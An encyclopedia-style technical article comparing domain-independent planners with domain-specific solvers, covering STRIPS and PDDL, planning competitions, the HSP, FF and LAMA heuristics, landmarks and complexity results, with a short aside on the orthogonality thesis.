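# Domain-independent planners versus domain-specific solvers in automated planning

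## What a general planner is and what is being compared

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with programs, called planners, that find a sequence of actions leading from a given situation to a given goal. Some planners are *domain-specific*, meaning they do only one job. *Current Trends in Automated Planning* (Nau, 2007) gives three examples that have been put to practical use: the planning and scheduling software behind NASA's Mars rovers, a system that plans the bends for a sheet-metal machine, and the card-play planner that helped the program Bridge Baron win the 1997 world championship of computer bridge. Other planners are *domain-independent*, or general. They accept any problem written in a standard language, with the goal as part of the input, and search for a solution without any other knowledge of the subject. General planners have dominated research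 for nearly all of the field's history, which *Make Planning Research Rigorous Again!* (Katz, Kokel and colleagues, 2025) traces to the 1960s and the work on the robot Shakey.

The obvious concern about a general planner is efficiency, since a program that knows nothing about trucks ought to plan deliveries worse than one written for deliveries. Experiments can partly show how much worse, but the answer also depends on what counts as a planning problem and what "general" and "worse" mean.

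### The planning task

Most of the research concerns *classical planning*, which describes the world as a list of facts, each of them true or false. A state is the set of facts that are true at a given moment, and anything missing from the set is false. A *planning task* then consists of an initial state, a set of actions and a goal condition. Each action *a* has a precondition pre(*a*), an add list add(*a*) and a delete list del(*a*), all of them sets of facts. The action is applicable in a state *s* if *s* contains every fact in pre(*a*), and applying it produces the new state

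*s*′ = (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*),

that is, the old state without the deleted facts and with the added ones. A plan is a sequence of actions, each applicable when its turn comes, that ends in a state containing every goal fact. This formalism has the name STRIPS, after an early planner. *Semantic Partial Grounding via LLMs* (2026) gives the rule in the form above, while Hoffmann (2005), in *Where "Ignoring Delete Lists" Works*, adds first and deletes afterwards. The order matters only for an action that has the same fact on both lists.

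In a small example of a delivery problem, one road joins A to B and another joins B to C. A truck is at A and a parcel is at B. The goal is to have the parcel at C and the truck back at A. Seven facts are enough to describe any state: the truck is at A, at B or at C, and the parcel is at A, at B, at C or in the truck. There are three kinds of action.

| Action | Precondition | Add list | Delete list |
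|---|---|---|---|
| Drive from x to y, along a road | truck at x | truck at y | truck at x |
| Load at x | truck at x, parcel at x | parcel in truck | parcel at x |
| Unload at x | truck at x, parcel in truck | parcel at x | parcel in truck |

Filling in the places gives ten concrete actions. Only one, driving from A to B, is applicable at the start. This action deletes "truck at A" and adds "truck at B", which makes loading possible. The shortest plan has six steps: drive to B, load, drive to C, unload, drive to B, drive to A. The truck needs four drives to reach C and return, and the parcel must be loaded and unloaded once. Half of the goal, the truck being at A, already holds at the start, but every plan has to undo it temporarily.

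This task has 12 possible states (three positions for the truck times four for the parcel), so one could draw the complete graph of states and read off the shortest route. Larger tasks quickly make this impossible. With *n* places, *k* parcels and a truck that can hold them all, there are *n*(*n* + 1)^*k* states. Ten places and eighty parcels give about 2 × 10^84, more than the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe. Nau makes the same point about classical planning as a whole, which looks trivial because it is only a search for a path in a graph, but the graph is too large to write out. A planner has to work from the compact description, and it usually decides where to look first with a *heuristic*, a quickly computed estimate of the distance from a state to the goal.

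### Domains, instances and scores

The standard input language is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. It divides a task into two files. The *domain* file holds the shared rules: the types of object, the kinds of fact and the action templates. The *problem* file holds the objects, the initial state and the goal. In PDDL the driving action looks like this:

```
(:action drive
  :parameters (?x ?y)
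  :precondition (and (truck-at ?x) (road ?x ?y))
  :effect (and (truck-at ?y) (not (truck-at ?x))))
```

and the goal is one line of the other file:

```
(:goal (and (parcel-at C) (truck-at A)))
```

One domain file can be paired with any number of problem files, and each pairing is an *instance* of the domain. Hoffmann's definition allows a domain to have infinitely many instances, so it makes sense to ask how a planner's running time grows within a domain.

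PDDL appeared in 1998 with the first International Planning Competition, which began a series of public contests between planners. Before that, according to Katz and colleagues, planners read different languages and were hard to compare. The organisers write new domains for each contest so that planners are tested on problems their developers have not seen, and they run every planner on the same hardware with the same time and memory limits.

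*Optimal* planning requires a plan with provably the lowest cost. *Satisficing* planning accepts any plan, though lower-cost plans are better. In *agile* planning, only the time needed to find a plan matters. The classical part of IPC 2023 had one track for each. In the delivery example, a satisficing planner could return an eight-step plan in which the truck loads the parcel and makes an unnecessary trip back to A before driving to C. An optimal planner must return a six-step plan and rule out every shorter one, which often takes more computation than finding the plan.

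The most common score is *coverage*, which gives one point for each instance solved within the limits. Coverage suits optimal planning best, because every solved instance there has an equally good plan. For satisficing planning, the competitions also use a relative score, the cost of the best plan found by any competitor divided by the cost of the planner's own plan. The eight-step delivery would earn 6/8, or 0.75, whereas coverage would give it a full point. No single score has been entirely satisfactory. Long and Fox (2003), in *The 3rd International Planning Competition*, recall that the organisers in 1998 tried to combine speed and plan length in one score, got counter-intuitive results with only five planners in the contest, and went back to reporting the two separately.

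### From general planner to single-purpose program

Hoffmann, Edelkamp and colleagues (2006) require a domain-independent planner to find plans fully automatically from a declarative description, which states the rules without advice on how to use them. Lecture slides from Linköping University put the same requirement in terms of the developer of the search algorithm, who does not know which tasks it will have to solve. A general planner of the usual kind therefore gets no information from names. It handles a truck the same way in a "mystery domain", where planning researchers have replaced the names of facts and objects with random words. A language model, however, has been trained on text about trucks, and Katz and colleagues caution that meaningless names may impair its performance.

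A first step towards specializing a planner is to change its settings but not its code. Fast Downward, the most widely used planning system, is a collection of search algorithms and heuristics, and a person or another program can choose among them to suit a particular domain. Even in competitions, the distinction between a general planner and a tuned one is not always clear. LPG, which won first prize among the fully automated planners in 2002, ran with some hand-set parameters in a few cases. Long and Fox report that its developers later repeated the tests with automatic settings throughout and found no significant difference in general.

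A *hand-coded* planner keeps a general search engine, but a person writes extra knowledge for each domain (Nau's term is "domain-configurable"). Nau gives the example of a trip from the University of Maryland to a laboratory in Toulouse. A general planner that can choose among walking, cycling, taxis and flights may first build many absurd plans, such as walking to Baltimore, cycling to Philadelphia and taking a taxi to Pittsburgh. A person can prevent this by supplying a *method*, a recipe that breaks a long journey into buying a ticket, getting to the airport, flying, and travelling on from the other airport. The planner SHOP2 uses methods of this kind. Another planner, TLPlan, uses *control rules*, which specify the branches that the search engine should abandon.

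The *domain-specific solver*, at the far end, is a program for only one domain. It may not need to search. In Blocksworld, a classic test domain in which a robot hand rearranges stacks of blocks, Katz and colleagues describe a two-stage procedure that solves every instance by putting all the blocks on the table and then building the stacks that the goal asks for. Each block moves at most twice, so the plan is short, although it may not be the shortest. Finding the shortest plan in Blocksworld is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that stays fast on all large instances.

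Nau ranks the main types by human effort and performance but gives no numbers. General planners need the least effort for a new domain and typically perform worst in it. A good domain-specific solver needs the most effort and can perform best, and a hand-coded planner should come close to that performance with less work. The ranking is plausible, though Nau helped develop SHOP2 and is not neutral. The effort ranking is also hard to check. Long and Fox tried to assess how much work it took to write control rules in 2002 but found no useful way to quantify it. Timed comparisons of general and hand-coded planners therefore leave out the hours or weeks a person spent on the rules.

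### Any goal and any domain

People use "general" for two abilities. In the notation of *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models* (2025), a domain model is a pair ⟨*F*, *A*⟩ of facts and actions, and a problem adds an initial state *I* and a goal *G*. One ability is to handle any *G* while *F* and *A* stay fixed, and the other is to handle any *F* and *A* as well.

The Blocksworld procedure has only the first ability. It can build whatever stacks the goal describes, but it cannot plan deliveries. When a general planner loses to it, the loss reflects the performance the planner gives up to handle other domains, since neither program knew the goal in advance. Measuring the effect of not knowing the goal would require a different comparison. For instance, one could run a delivery program that only ever brings parcels to C and sends the truck home to A against a program that takes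 any delivery goal under the same road map and rules.

In practice the two abilities are hard to separate, because knowledge about a domain often contains assumptions about what people will want in it. Nau gives a control rule for a harbour where cranes move containers between piles. The rule is that a crane should never pick up the top container of a pile unless some container in that pile has to go to another pile. Nau states the condition that all goals are about which container belongs in which pile. If the goal were instead that a crane is holding a certain container, the rule would prune the step that achieves it. A planner with such rules may beat a general planner partly because its author knew the domain and partly because its author knew the kind of goal, and we cannot tell from the finishing times how much each contributed.

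Both abilities are also more limited than the word "any" suggests. In classical planning, a goal is a condition on the final state, so it cannot be a constraint such as "never drive through B" or a utility function that assigns a degree of value to every outcome. The world has to be finite, fully known and deterministic, only the plan's actions can change it, and actions take no time. Bridge meets three of the eight assumptions on Nau's list, and Mars exploration and sheet-metal bending meet none. Later versions of PDDL widened the range considerably by adding durations, numerical quantities and preferences, but a general planner can still handle only the domains its language can express.

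### Two ways of being slower

In an invented example, a domain-specific delivery program takes a thousandth of a second per parcel. Planner P takes a hundred times as long, however many parcels there are. Planner Q matches the delivery program's speed at ten parcels, but its running time doubles with each additional parcel.

| Parcels | Specific program | Planner P | Planner Q |
|---|---|---|---|
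| 10 | 0.01 seconds | 1 second | 0.01 seconds |
| 30 | 0.03 seconds | 3 seconds | 3 hours |
| 50 | 0.05 seconds | 5 seconds | about 348 years |

P is slower by a constant factor, so a computer a hundred times as fast would make up the difference, and many users would never notice it. Q's running time grows faster as parcels are added, so the same computer would let it handle only six or seven more. The practical meaning of a report that general planners are "much slower" depends almost entirely on which kind of slowdown it describes.

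Coverage can conceal the difference. With a time limit of half an hour, Q solves instances of up to 27 parcels and P solves instances of up to 18,000. On a test set that stops at 20 parcels, all three programs solve every instance, and Q looks better than P because it is faster on the smaller ones. The results therefore depend heavily on which instances the organisers choose, and Katz and colleagues recommend testing how a method scales as the instances become harder. Long and Fox likewise analysed speed and scaling separately. A finite set of running times can only suggest a growth rate, and establishing one for every instance of a domain requires a proof.

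### The orthogonality thesis

General planners also figure in a philosophical argument. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the *orthogonality thesis*, that an agent's level of intelligence places almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal can be. By intelligence he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, and he supports the thesis by arguing that the search for good plans "can be performed in the service of any goal". A planner that reads its goal from a file seems to be a simple example, since the same code searches for a plan whether the goal is "parcel at C" or "parcel at A". Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013) grants that the thesis would be "trivially true" for an agent of this design, with its utility function as a separate input, and argues for it in designs that have no such separate part.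 How much the planner example proves depends on the version of the thesis. *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry on the AI alignment website Arbital, distinguishes a weak form, that an agent pursuing a given tractable goal is possible, from a strong form, that such an agent need face no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. If a planner accepted every goal but pursued some far more slowly than a purpose-built program could, it would be an example of only the weak form.

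## How general planners guide their search: relaxed plans and landmarks

How far a general planner falls behind a purpose-built program depends heavily on its heuristic. The most successful general planners of the 2000s searched forward from the initial state. They applied the applicable actions, estimated how far each resulting state was from the goal, and continued from a state with a low estimate. Someone writing a delivery program could base this estimate on road distances and parcel counts, but a general planner has to derive it from the preconditions, add lists and delete lists in the input.

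### Planning as if nothing were ever undone

A common heuristic estimate is the length of a solution to a simplified version of the problem. In planning, the most successful simplification has been the *delete relaxation*, which empties the delete list of every action. Actions can then make facts true but never false. In Hoffmann's example from *FF*, a robot that moves from A to B is afterwards in both places at once.

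The value *h*+(*s*) is the length of a shortest plan for the relaxed task from state *s*. In the delivery example, *h*+ is 4 at the start: drive to B, load, drive to C, unload. The goal also requires the truck to be at A, but that fact is true at the start and no relaxed action deletes it, so the relaxed plan needs no return journey. The real task does need one and takes six steps.

*h*+ never exceeds the actual distance, because any real plan also works in the relaxed task, where extra true facts cannot block an action. But it can be far lower. Hoffmann points out that in the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, a relaxed plan for *n* discs needs only *n* steps. The real puzzle needs 2^*n* − 1, so with ten discs the estimate is 10 and the actual distance is 1,023.

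Even *h*+ takes too long to compute exactly, because finding the shortest relaxed plan is NP-hard and the planner needs a new estimate for every state it examines. Practical planners therefore approximate *h*+, and the main early systems differ in how they do it.

### Adding up the subgoals: HSP

The planner HSP showed at the 1998 competition that this kind of search could keep up with the leading methods of the time. Bonet and Geffner (2001), in *Planning as heuristic search*, describe it as a program that extracts its heuristic automatically from the STRIPS description. It gives each fact *p* a weight *w*(*p*), which estimates the number of steps needed to make *p* true. Facts that hold in the current state have weight 0. For any other fact,

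*w*(*p*) = 1 + the minimum, over all actions *a* that add *p*, of Σ *w*(*q*) for *q* in pre(*a*).

The estimate for the state is the sum of the weights of the goal facts.

At the start of the delivery example, "truck at A" and "parcel at B" have weight 0, "truck at B" has weight 1 and "truck at C" has weight 2. Loading at B requires the truck to be there, so "parcel in truck" also has weight 2. Unloading at C requires both the truck at C and the parcel in the truck, so "parcel at C" has weight 1 + 2 + 2 = 5. The other goal fact already holds, so the total is 5.

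The relaxed task needs only four steps. HSP estimates five because it counts the drive from A to B twice, once for getting the truck to C and once for loading the parcel. Keyder and Geffner (2008) explain that the sum assumes the planner achieves each subgoal independently and without side effects, an assumption they say is normally false.

The double counting can mislead the search. *The FF Planning System* (Hoffmann and Nebel, 2011) gives an example from the Gripper domain, in which a robot with two grippers carries balls from one room to another. Suppose the robot holds one ball and *n* more are waiting. HSP's estimate is 4*n* − 2 if the robot picks up a second ball and 3*n* + 1 if it leaves with one gripper empty. With four or more balls waiting, leaving gets the lower estimate, although it wastes half the robot's capacity.

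### Extracting a relaxed plan: FF

FF, short for Fast-Forward, was the most successful fully automatic planner at the 2000 competition. It uses the same relaxation as HSP, but it constructs an explicit relaxed plan and counts the actions in it. A first pass goes forward from the current state and records when each fact and action can first appear. For the delivery example it produces these layers:

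| Layer | New facts | New applicable actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | truck at A, parcel at B | drive A to B |
| 1 | truck at B | load at B, drive B to C, drive B to A |
| 2 | truck at C, parcel in truck | unload at A, B or C, drive C to B |
| 3 | parcel at A, parcel at C | |

Layer 3 is the first to contain the whole goal, so the forward pass stops there.

A second pass then works backward from the goal. "Truck at A" is already true in layer 0, so it needs no action. To achieve "parcel at C", the planner selects unloading the parcel at C, which requires "truck at C" and "parcel in truck" from layer 2. It selects driving from B to C to achieve "truck at C" and loading the parcel at B to achieve "parcel in truck". Both actions require "truck at B", so the planner adds the drive from A to B once. The relaxed plan therefore has four actions.

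No action in the relaxed task can interfere with another, so the backward pass never has to revise a choice, and Hoffmann and Nebel prove that the whole procedure takes polynomial time. When several actions could make a fact true, FF picks one whose preconditions appear in early layers. The resulting plan has length *h*+ in this example, but it is not always the shortest relaxed plan.

Along the best real plan, the estimates develop as follows:

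| State | Actual distance | HSP | FF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| After driving to B | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| After loading | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| After driving to C | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| After unloading | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| After driving to B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After driving to A | 0 | 0 | 0 |

FF's estimate does not improve after the first drive. The truck has one fewer drive left, but it is no longer at A, so the relaxed plan has to include a drive back. The same happens on the way from B to C. HSP's estimate falls after the first drive, but only because its double counting happens to cancel the other error.

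FF handles such flat stretches, or plateaus, with a method called *enforced hill-climbing*. From the current state it examines all states one action away, then all states two actions away, and so on, until it finds a state with a strictly lower estimate. It permanently adds the actions leading there to its plan and starts again from the new state. In the delivery example, FF has to search two actions ahead twice (driving to B and loading, then driving to C and unloading). The last two drives each lower the estimate immediately.

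On 12 states this takes almost no computation. If ten roads in a line separated A from B, however, no state would have a lower estimate until the eleventh action, when the truck loads the parcel. With one truck, the planner would still have few other states to examine along the way, but the number rises steeply with many vehicles and parcels. If a hundred actions are applicable in each state, there are a hundred states to examine after one step and up to a million after three.

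The plateaus in the competition problems were mostly short. In Logistics, where trucks and aeroplanes carry packages, Hoffmann and Nebel observed that a better state was usually one action away, sometimes two and very rarely three, whatever the size of the task. They also showed that with exact values of *h*+, the distance to a better state is at most *d* + 1, where *d* is the largest number of moves a vehicle needs to get from one place to another. In the available Logistics tasks, *d* was 1. Hoffmann later proved similar bounds for several other domains.

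### Helpful actions and their failures

FF also uses the relaxed plan to limit which actions it considers. It calls an applicable action *helpful* if the action adds a fact that the backward pass needed at layer 1, and its enforced hill-climbing examines only helpful actions. When the truck is at B with the parcel on board, it can drive to C, drive to A, or unload the parcel at B. The backward pass needed "truck at C" and "truck at A" at layer 1, so FF discards the unloading action.

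Driving to A then is also pointless, but it passes the test because "truck at A" is a goal. FF catches this mistake with another rule. If an action has just achieved a goal fact and the relaxed plan from the new state contains an action that would delete that fact, FF abandons the state. Here the relaxed plan would start by driving away from A. FF also tries to order the goals sensibly before searching. If it puts the parcel's goal before the truck's, it first searches for "parcel at C" alone, and both plateaus disappear.

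To find out which parts of FF mattered, Hoffmann and Nebel built eight planners by switching three features on and off: FF's estimate in place of HSP's, enforced hill-climbing in place of ordinary hill-climbing, and the restriction to helpful actions. They ran them on 939 tasks from 20 domains, with a 150-second limit per task. FF's estimate improved running times significantly in eight to ten domains, depending on the other settings, though often by a small factor. Enforced hill-climbing had mixed results on its own, but combined with helpful actions it improved performance in 16 of the 20 domains.

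Helpful actions made the largest difference. In the Schedule domain, which assigns objects to machines, FF reached 637 states on one task with 50 objects. Those states had 523,030 successors in total, of which only 7,663 counted as helpful. With the other two features on, restricting the search to helpful actions cut the average time in that domain from 141 seconds to 14.

In Briefcaseworld, the same restriction removes every real solution. Objects travel in a briefcase, and moving the briefcase moves everything inside it. A relaxed plan never has to take anything out, because in the relaxed problem an object that moves also remains where it was. FF therefore discards the actions that take objects out, which every real solution needs. The best version without the restriction averaged about six seconds per task, while every version with it averaged the full 150 seconds.

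Enforced hill-climbing can also lead to a *dead end*, a state from which no plan reaches the goal, such as one where an important vehicle has run out of fuel. It cannot undo a decision, so when it fails, FF discards everything and starts a slower search that keeps all the alternatives. That search solved many tasks from the card game Freecell where hill-climbing had failed, but it ran out of memory on larger tasks with limited fuel.

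FF's most revealing failure was on random satisfiability problems, which Hoffmann and Nebel translated into PDDL as an added test domain. Each action permanently sets one variable to true or false, and the goal is to satisfy a list of logical clauses. In the relaxed task a variable can be true and false at once, so FF's estimate reflects little more than the number of variables still to set. Although no task had more than 30 variables, FF solved only the small instances and two of the larger ones. Blackbox, a general planner that uses satisfiability algorithms, scaled much better.

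FF's designers tuned the planner on examples from eight familiar domains, and they acknowledge that this biased it towards those examples. FF receives no domain-specific advice when it runs, but its search method suits the kinds of problem that planning researchers were using at the time.

### Facts that every plan must pass through

Planners can also guide their search with *landmarks*, which are facts that must be true at some point in every plan for the task. A relaxed plan, by contrast, is one possible route through a simplified version of the task. Hoffmann, Porteous and Sebastia (2011), in *Ordered Landmarks in Planning*, prove that deciding whether a fact is a landmark is PSPACE-complete, so it is in general as hard as deciding whether a plan exists. Planners therefore use quick methods that find some landmarks but may miss others.

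The usual method of finding landmarks works back from the goal. Every goal fact is a landmark, because it must be true at the end. For each landmark that does not hold at the start, the planner collects the actions that could make it true for the first time. Any precondition that all these actions share is also a landmark.

In the delivery example, the search begins with "parcel at C" and "truck at A". Only unloading at C can produce the first, so "truck at C" and "parcel in truck" are landmarks. The truck can reach C only from B, which adds "truck at B". Loading is possible at A, B or C in principle, but the first loading must happen at B, where the parcel starts, so "parcel at B" is a landmark too. That makes six:

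- truck at A
- truck at B
- truck at C
- parcel at B
- parcel in truck
- parcel at C

Of the seven facts in the task, only "parcel at A" is missing. The restriction to the *first* time matters here because the three loading actions share no precondition.

The possible first actions are hard to identify, and a careless approximation produces false landmarks. Hoffmann and colleagues give the example of a road map where one can travel from A to D either through E or by a longer route through B and C. Their first pass considers only the earliest way to reach D, so it wrongly produces "at E" as a candidate landmark. A second pass removes every action that adds "at E" and checks whether the relaxed task still has a solution. It does, by the longer route, so the planner drops the candidate. If the relaxed task had become unsolvable, "at E" would certainly have been a landmark.

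The planner also works out an order for the landmarks. Some orders hold in every plan. For example, immediately before the parcel first arrives at C, it must be in the truck. Other orders are *reasonable*, meaning that the opposite order would force the planner to achieve something twice. It is reasonable to load the parcel before driving to C, because a truck that goes to C first has to come back for the parcel and then return to C. Reasonable orders can only guide the search, because a planner that strictly obeyed them in Towers of Hanoi would find no solution.

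Hoffmann and colleagues used landmarks to break a task into pieces, by handing an existing planner the next few landmarks as temporary goals. This made FF faster, sometimes dramatically, in tests across eight domains, but usually at the price of slightly longer plans. The planner LAMA instead keeps the original goal and counts the landmarks that remain. Richter and Westphal (2014), in *The LAMA Planner*, define the set of remaining landmarks in a state *s* reached by a path π as

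*L*(*s*, π) = (*L* \ Accepted(*s*, π)) ∪ ReqAgain(*s*, π).

*L* is the set of all landmarks found. The planner *accepts* a landmark when it becomes true after all the landmarks ordered before it, and the landmark then stays accepted. An accepted landmark is *required again* if it has become false and either belongs to the goal or must be true immediately before some landmark not yet accepted.

At the start of the delivery example, "truck at A" and "parcel at B" are accepted and four landmarks remain. Driving to B achieves one of them, but the count stays at 4 because "truck at A" is a goal fact that is now false, so it is counted again. Along the whole plan the counts are 4, 4, 3, 2, 1, 1, 0. The count falls on the drive from B to C, where FF's estimate does not change, and stays the same for one step of the trip home, where FF's estimate falls.

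The count also handles one mistake better. Suppose that the truck drives to B and on to C without the parcel. FF's estimate remains 4. The landmark count can rise to 5, because the truck must return to B before it can load, and "truck at C" earns no credit while the loading that should precede it is outstanding. (This depends on LAMA keeping that reasonable order. It discards some reasonable orders when they form a loop, as several do in this task.)

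### How LAMA combines the two

LAMA, an extension of Fast Downward that won the satisficing track of the 2008 competition, uses the landmark count together with a variant of FF's heuristic. The two estimates are on different scales and are inaccurate for different states, so LAMA keeps a separate queue of unexplored states for each instead of merging them into one number. It takes states from the queues in turn, so a state that has a poor value on one estimate can still be explored early if it has a good value on the other.

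LAMA also uses each heuristic to identify *preferred operators*, which resemble FF's helpful actions. For the landmark heuristic, these are actions that immediately achieve an acceptable landmark. If there are none, LAMA uses the applicable actions from a relaxed plan to the nearest acceptable landmark. States reached by a preferred operator go into two preferred queues as well as the ordinary ones. Each queue has a priority, which drops by 1 whenever LAMA takes a state from it. When either heuristic reaches a new best value, LAMA adds 1,000 to the priority of both preferred queues, so the next thousand or so states come from those queues. Richter and Westphal found that increases of anywhere from 100 to 50,000 worked about equally well.

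LAMA only postpones unhelpful actions, whereas FF discards them until its first search has failed. A misleading relaxed plan can therefore slow LAMA's search, but it cannot remove the solution from it.

To save computation, LAMA computes a state's heuristic estimate only when it takes the state from a queue. Until then, the state has its parent's estimate, so sibling states are tied. Preferred operators are especially useful here because they distinguish between those siblings.

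The first search is greedy, meaning that it always follows the lowest estimate and stops at the first plan. LAMA then spends its remaining time looking for cheaper plans with *weighted A\** search, which ranks states by

*f*′ = *w* · *h* + *g*,

where *g* is the cost of reaching the state, *h* is the estimated cost of the rest and *w* is a weight. A large weight makes the search nearly greedy, and a smaller one gives more importance to the cost already incurred. After each success LAMA lowers the weight and begins again from the initial state, ignoring paths that already cost as much as its best plan.

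Restarting the search can produce a better plan than continuing it, even though the old queues still hold many unexplored states. Most of these states lie near the end of the plan just found, and a bad first move can make a low-cost plan impossible. Richter and Westphal illustrate this on a small grid. A search with weight 2 starts in the wrong direction and finds a route of cost 6. Continuing that search with weight 1.5 finds another route of cost 6, while a new search with weight 1.5 quickly finds the best route, of cost 5.

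### What each part contributed in 2008

The 2008 competition gave every action a cost and used the relative score, comparing each planner's best plan after 30 minutes with the best plan known. Unsolved instances earned nothing. Richter and Westphal ran six versions of LAMA on the 270 instances, testing three ways of treating costs, each with and without landmarks. The heuristics estimated only the number of steps in the first, only the cost in the second, and the sum of the two in the third, which LAMA used in the competition.

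| Heuristics | Treatment of costs | Instances solved | Score, first plans | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FF variant only | ignored | 254 | 180 | 220 |
| FF variant only | costs only | 224 | 171 | 194 |
| FF variant only | costs and steps | 223 | 162 | 201 |
| FF variant and landmarks | ignored | 254 | 182 | 229 |
| FF variant and landmarks | costs only | 249 | 183 | 217 |
| FF variant and landmarks | costs and steps | 252 | 182 | 227 |

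Surprisingly, estimating costs hurt performance. Without landmarks, a cost-sensitive heuristic solved about 30 fewer instances than one that ignored costs, and it ended with a lower score even though the contest rewarded low-cost plans. Adding landmarks recovered most of the lost instances. When the heuristics ignored costs, landmarks did not increase the number of instances solved, but they raised the final score from 220 to 229. LAMA would have done slightly better in the competition if its heuristics had ignored costs.

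Landmarks were a poor guide by themselves. A version guided only by the landmark count solved between 185 and 189 instances. On 1,512 older tasks without action costs, adding landmarks to the FF variant raised the number solved only from 1,348 to 1,354. The repeated searches affected the scores more than landmarks did, as the last two columns show.

Elevators was the worst domain for cost-sensitive search. Without landmarks, LAMA solved all 30 instances when it ignored costs and 15 when it used costs alone. Richter and Westphal attribute part of the problem to the same error that keeps the relaxed delivery truck at A. In their example, a lift must visit floors 0, 4 and 8, and the cost is 10 for travelling four floors and 14 for travelling eight. From floor 4, the relaxed lift can go both up and down without first returning to the middle, so the heuristic estimates a cost of 20. From floor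 0, the heuristic adds the costs of the best direct trips to each of the other floors and estimates 24. The real cost is 34 in both cases.

So when a passenger boards at floor 4 and wants to go to floor 8, moving the lift up is the right action but makes the estimate worse, and the planner first tries many useless combinations of boarding passengers. When the heuristic counts only steps, the estimate stays level instead of rising, which makes it easier for the planner to get through this part of the search. The limits on how many people fit into a lift added to the difficulty. After Richter and Westphal removed those limits, the costs-only version solved 29 instances.

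Landmarks also have a limitation, which appeared in the Openstacks domain, where a factory has to fill orders while keeping as few of them open at a time as possible. Landmarks can encode that each order must be started at some point, but not that starting it now is unnecessary. Planner versions that used landmarks opened orders too early, and the competition version's first plans scored about 14 points in this domain, compared with 20 without landmarks. However, it found those first plans faster, and its repeated searches then closed most of the gap.

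LAMA's lead over the other entrants did not depend on a fast implementation. In Richter and Westphal's recalculated scores, LAMA had 227 points and the runner-up, a baseline version of FF that ignored action costs, had 169, although the baseline had trouble reading the large files in one domain. LAMA would have scored 218 with only 3 minutes per task, and 183 with 18 seconds, a hundredth of the time allowed.

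### The same procedure for every goal

The goal enters all these calculations as data. HSP adds up the weights of the facts in the goal, FF's backward pass begins with them, and so does the search for landmarks. Bonet and Geffner contrast HSP with specialized solvers for the 24-Puzzle and Rubik's Cube, because it has one general mechanism for extracting heuristics. If a user changes the goal line of the delivery problem, the planner builds a new estimator without any new code:

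| Goal | Shortest relaxed plan | *h*+ | Actual distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| parcel at C, truck at A | drive to B, load, drive to C, unload | 4 | 6 |
| parcel at C | drive to B, load, drive to C, unload | 4 | 4 |
| parcel at A | drive to B, load, unload at A | 3 | 4 |

The landmarks also change automatically. When the goal is "parcel at A", the list loses "truck at C" and "parcel at C" and gains "parcel at A".

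The accuracy of the estimate depends on the goal. When the goal is only to have the parcel at C, *h*+ falls by one with every step of the best plan, and enforced hill-climbing never has to look more than one action ahead. Requiring the truck to return to A as well creates two plateaus, even though the map and actions are the same. A general planner accepts both goals equally easily, but it gets better guidance for the first.

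## What complexity theory and search-space analysis show

Some planning tasks are hard for every program, so a general planner may be slow on them for reasons other than its generality. Complexity theory helps to identify such tasks. It classifies problems by how fast the time or memory they require grows with the size of the input. A method runs in *polynomial time* if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size, and theorists usually treat problems without such a method as intractable.

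### The hardest planning tasks

Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that deciding whether a STRIPS task has a plan is *PSPACE-complete*, meaning it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any PSPACE-complete problem, and a method for one would give a method for all.

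One half of the proof shows that planning needs little memory, though it may take a long time. A task with *n* facts has at most 2^*n* states, and a plan that visits the same state twice can leave out the loop, so the shortest plan has fewer than 2^*n* steps. To find out whether such a plan exists, a program can try every state as the halfway point and check each half in the same way, reusing the same memory. After about *n* halvings only single steps remain, so the program stores at most about *n* states at once.

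The other half shows that planning can simulate any computation that uses polynomial memory. Bylander starts from a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Facts record which symbol is at each position, three actions reproduce each step of the machine, and the goal is that the machine accepts its input. A plan therefore exists exactly when the machine accepts. These actions need at most two preconditions and two effects each. Loading a parcel in the delivery example also has two preconditions and two effects (one added fact and one deleted fact), but finding some way to deliver the parcels is easy. The simplicity of a task's actions therefore reveals very little about how hard the task will be.

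Much of the difficulty comes from delete lists. Without them, and with no preconditions that require a fact to be false, deciding whether a plan exists takes only polynomial time. This makes it practical for FF to look for a relaxed plan from every state it evaluates. But deciding whether there is a plan of at most *k* steps remains NP-complete. A proposed plan is quick to check, but nobody knows a polynomial-time way to find one in every case, even if each action has one precondition and adds one fact. Suppose, for example, that visiting a shop takes one action and each purchase takes another. Any set of shops that together stock everything on the list gives a plan, but the shortest plan requires the smallest such set, which is NP-hard to find.

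Bylander called the results "not encouraging for domain-independent planning", but the theorem applies to any program that accepts every STRIPS task, however much its author knows about particular domains. A domain-specific solver avoids this limit only by accepting far fewer tasks. Bylander also identified three restricted kinds of planning that can be solved in polynomial time. They appeared to need very different algorithms, and Bylander expected research on general planning to become the study of many special-purpose problems.

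A proof that planning is PSPACE-complete means that every general planner will be slow on some tasks, unless PSPACE-complete problems turn out to be easy. It does not identify those tasks or show how often they occur in practice. *Solving Planning Tasks in Theory and Practice* (Helmert, 2006) contrasts planning with sorting, where programmers reject a method if its worst case is poor. In planning, breadth-first search has a better worst-case guarantee than a typical planner that translates tasks into satisfiability problems. Yet satisfiability planners were among the best optimal planners in 2006, and nobody seriously considered using breadth-first search.

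Average-case analysis is not much more informative. Bylander later studied randomly generated tasks, and Helmert points out that a trivial program solves the vast majority of them. If a goal fact is missing and no action can produce it, the program reports that there is no plan. Otherwise it keeps applying actions that increase the number of satisfied goals until it reaches the goal or no such action is left. Helmert considers this program useless for every interesting application of planning, despite its good average performance.

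### Which benchmark domains are hard for everyone

More useful results come from studying one domain at a time. Helmert (2006), in *New Complexity Results for Classical Planning Benchmarks*, classified the domains of the 2002 and 2004 competitions:

| Domain | Does a plan exist? | Is there a plan of at most *k* steps? |
|---|---|---|
| PSR (restoring a power supply) | polynomial | polynomial |
| Dining Philosophers, Optical Telegraph (finding deadlocks) | polynomial | polynomial |
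| Depots, Driverlog, Rovers, Satellite, Zenotravel | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Freecell | NP-complete | NP-complete |
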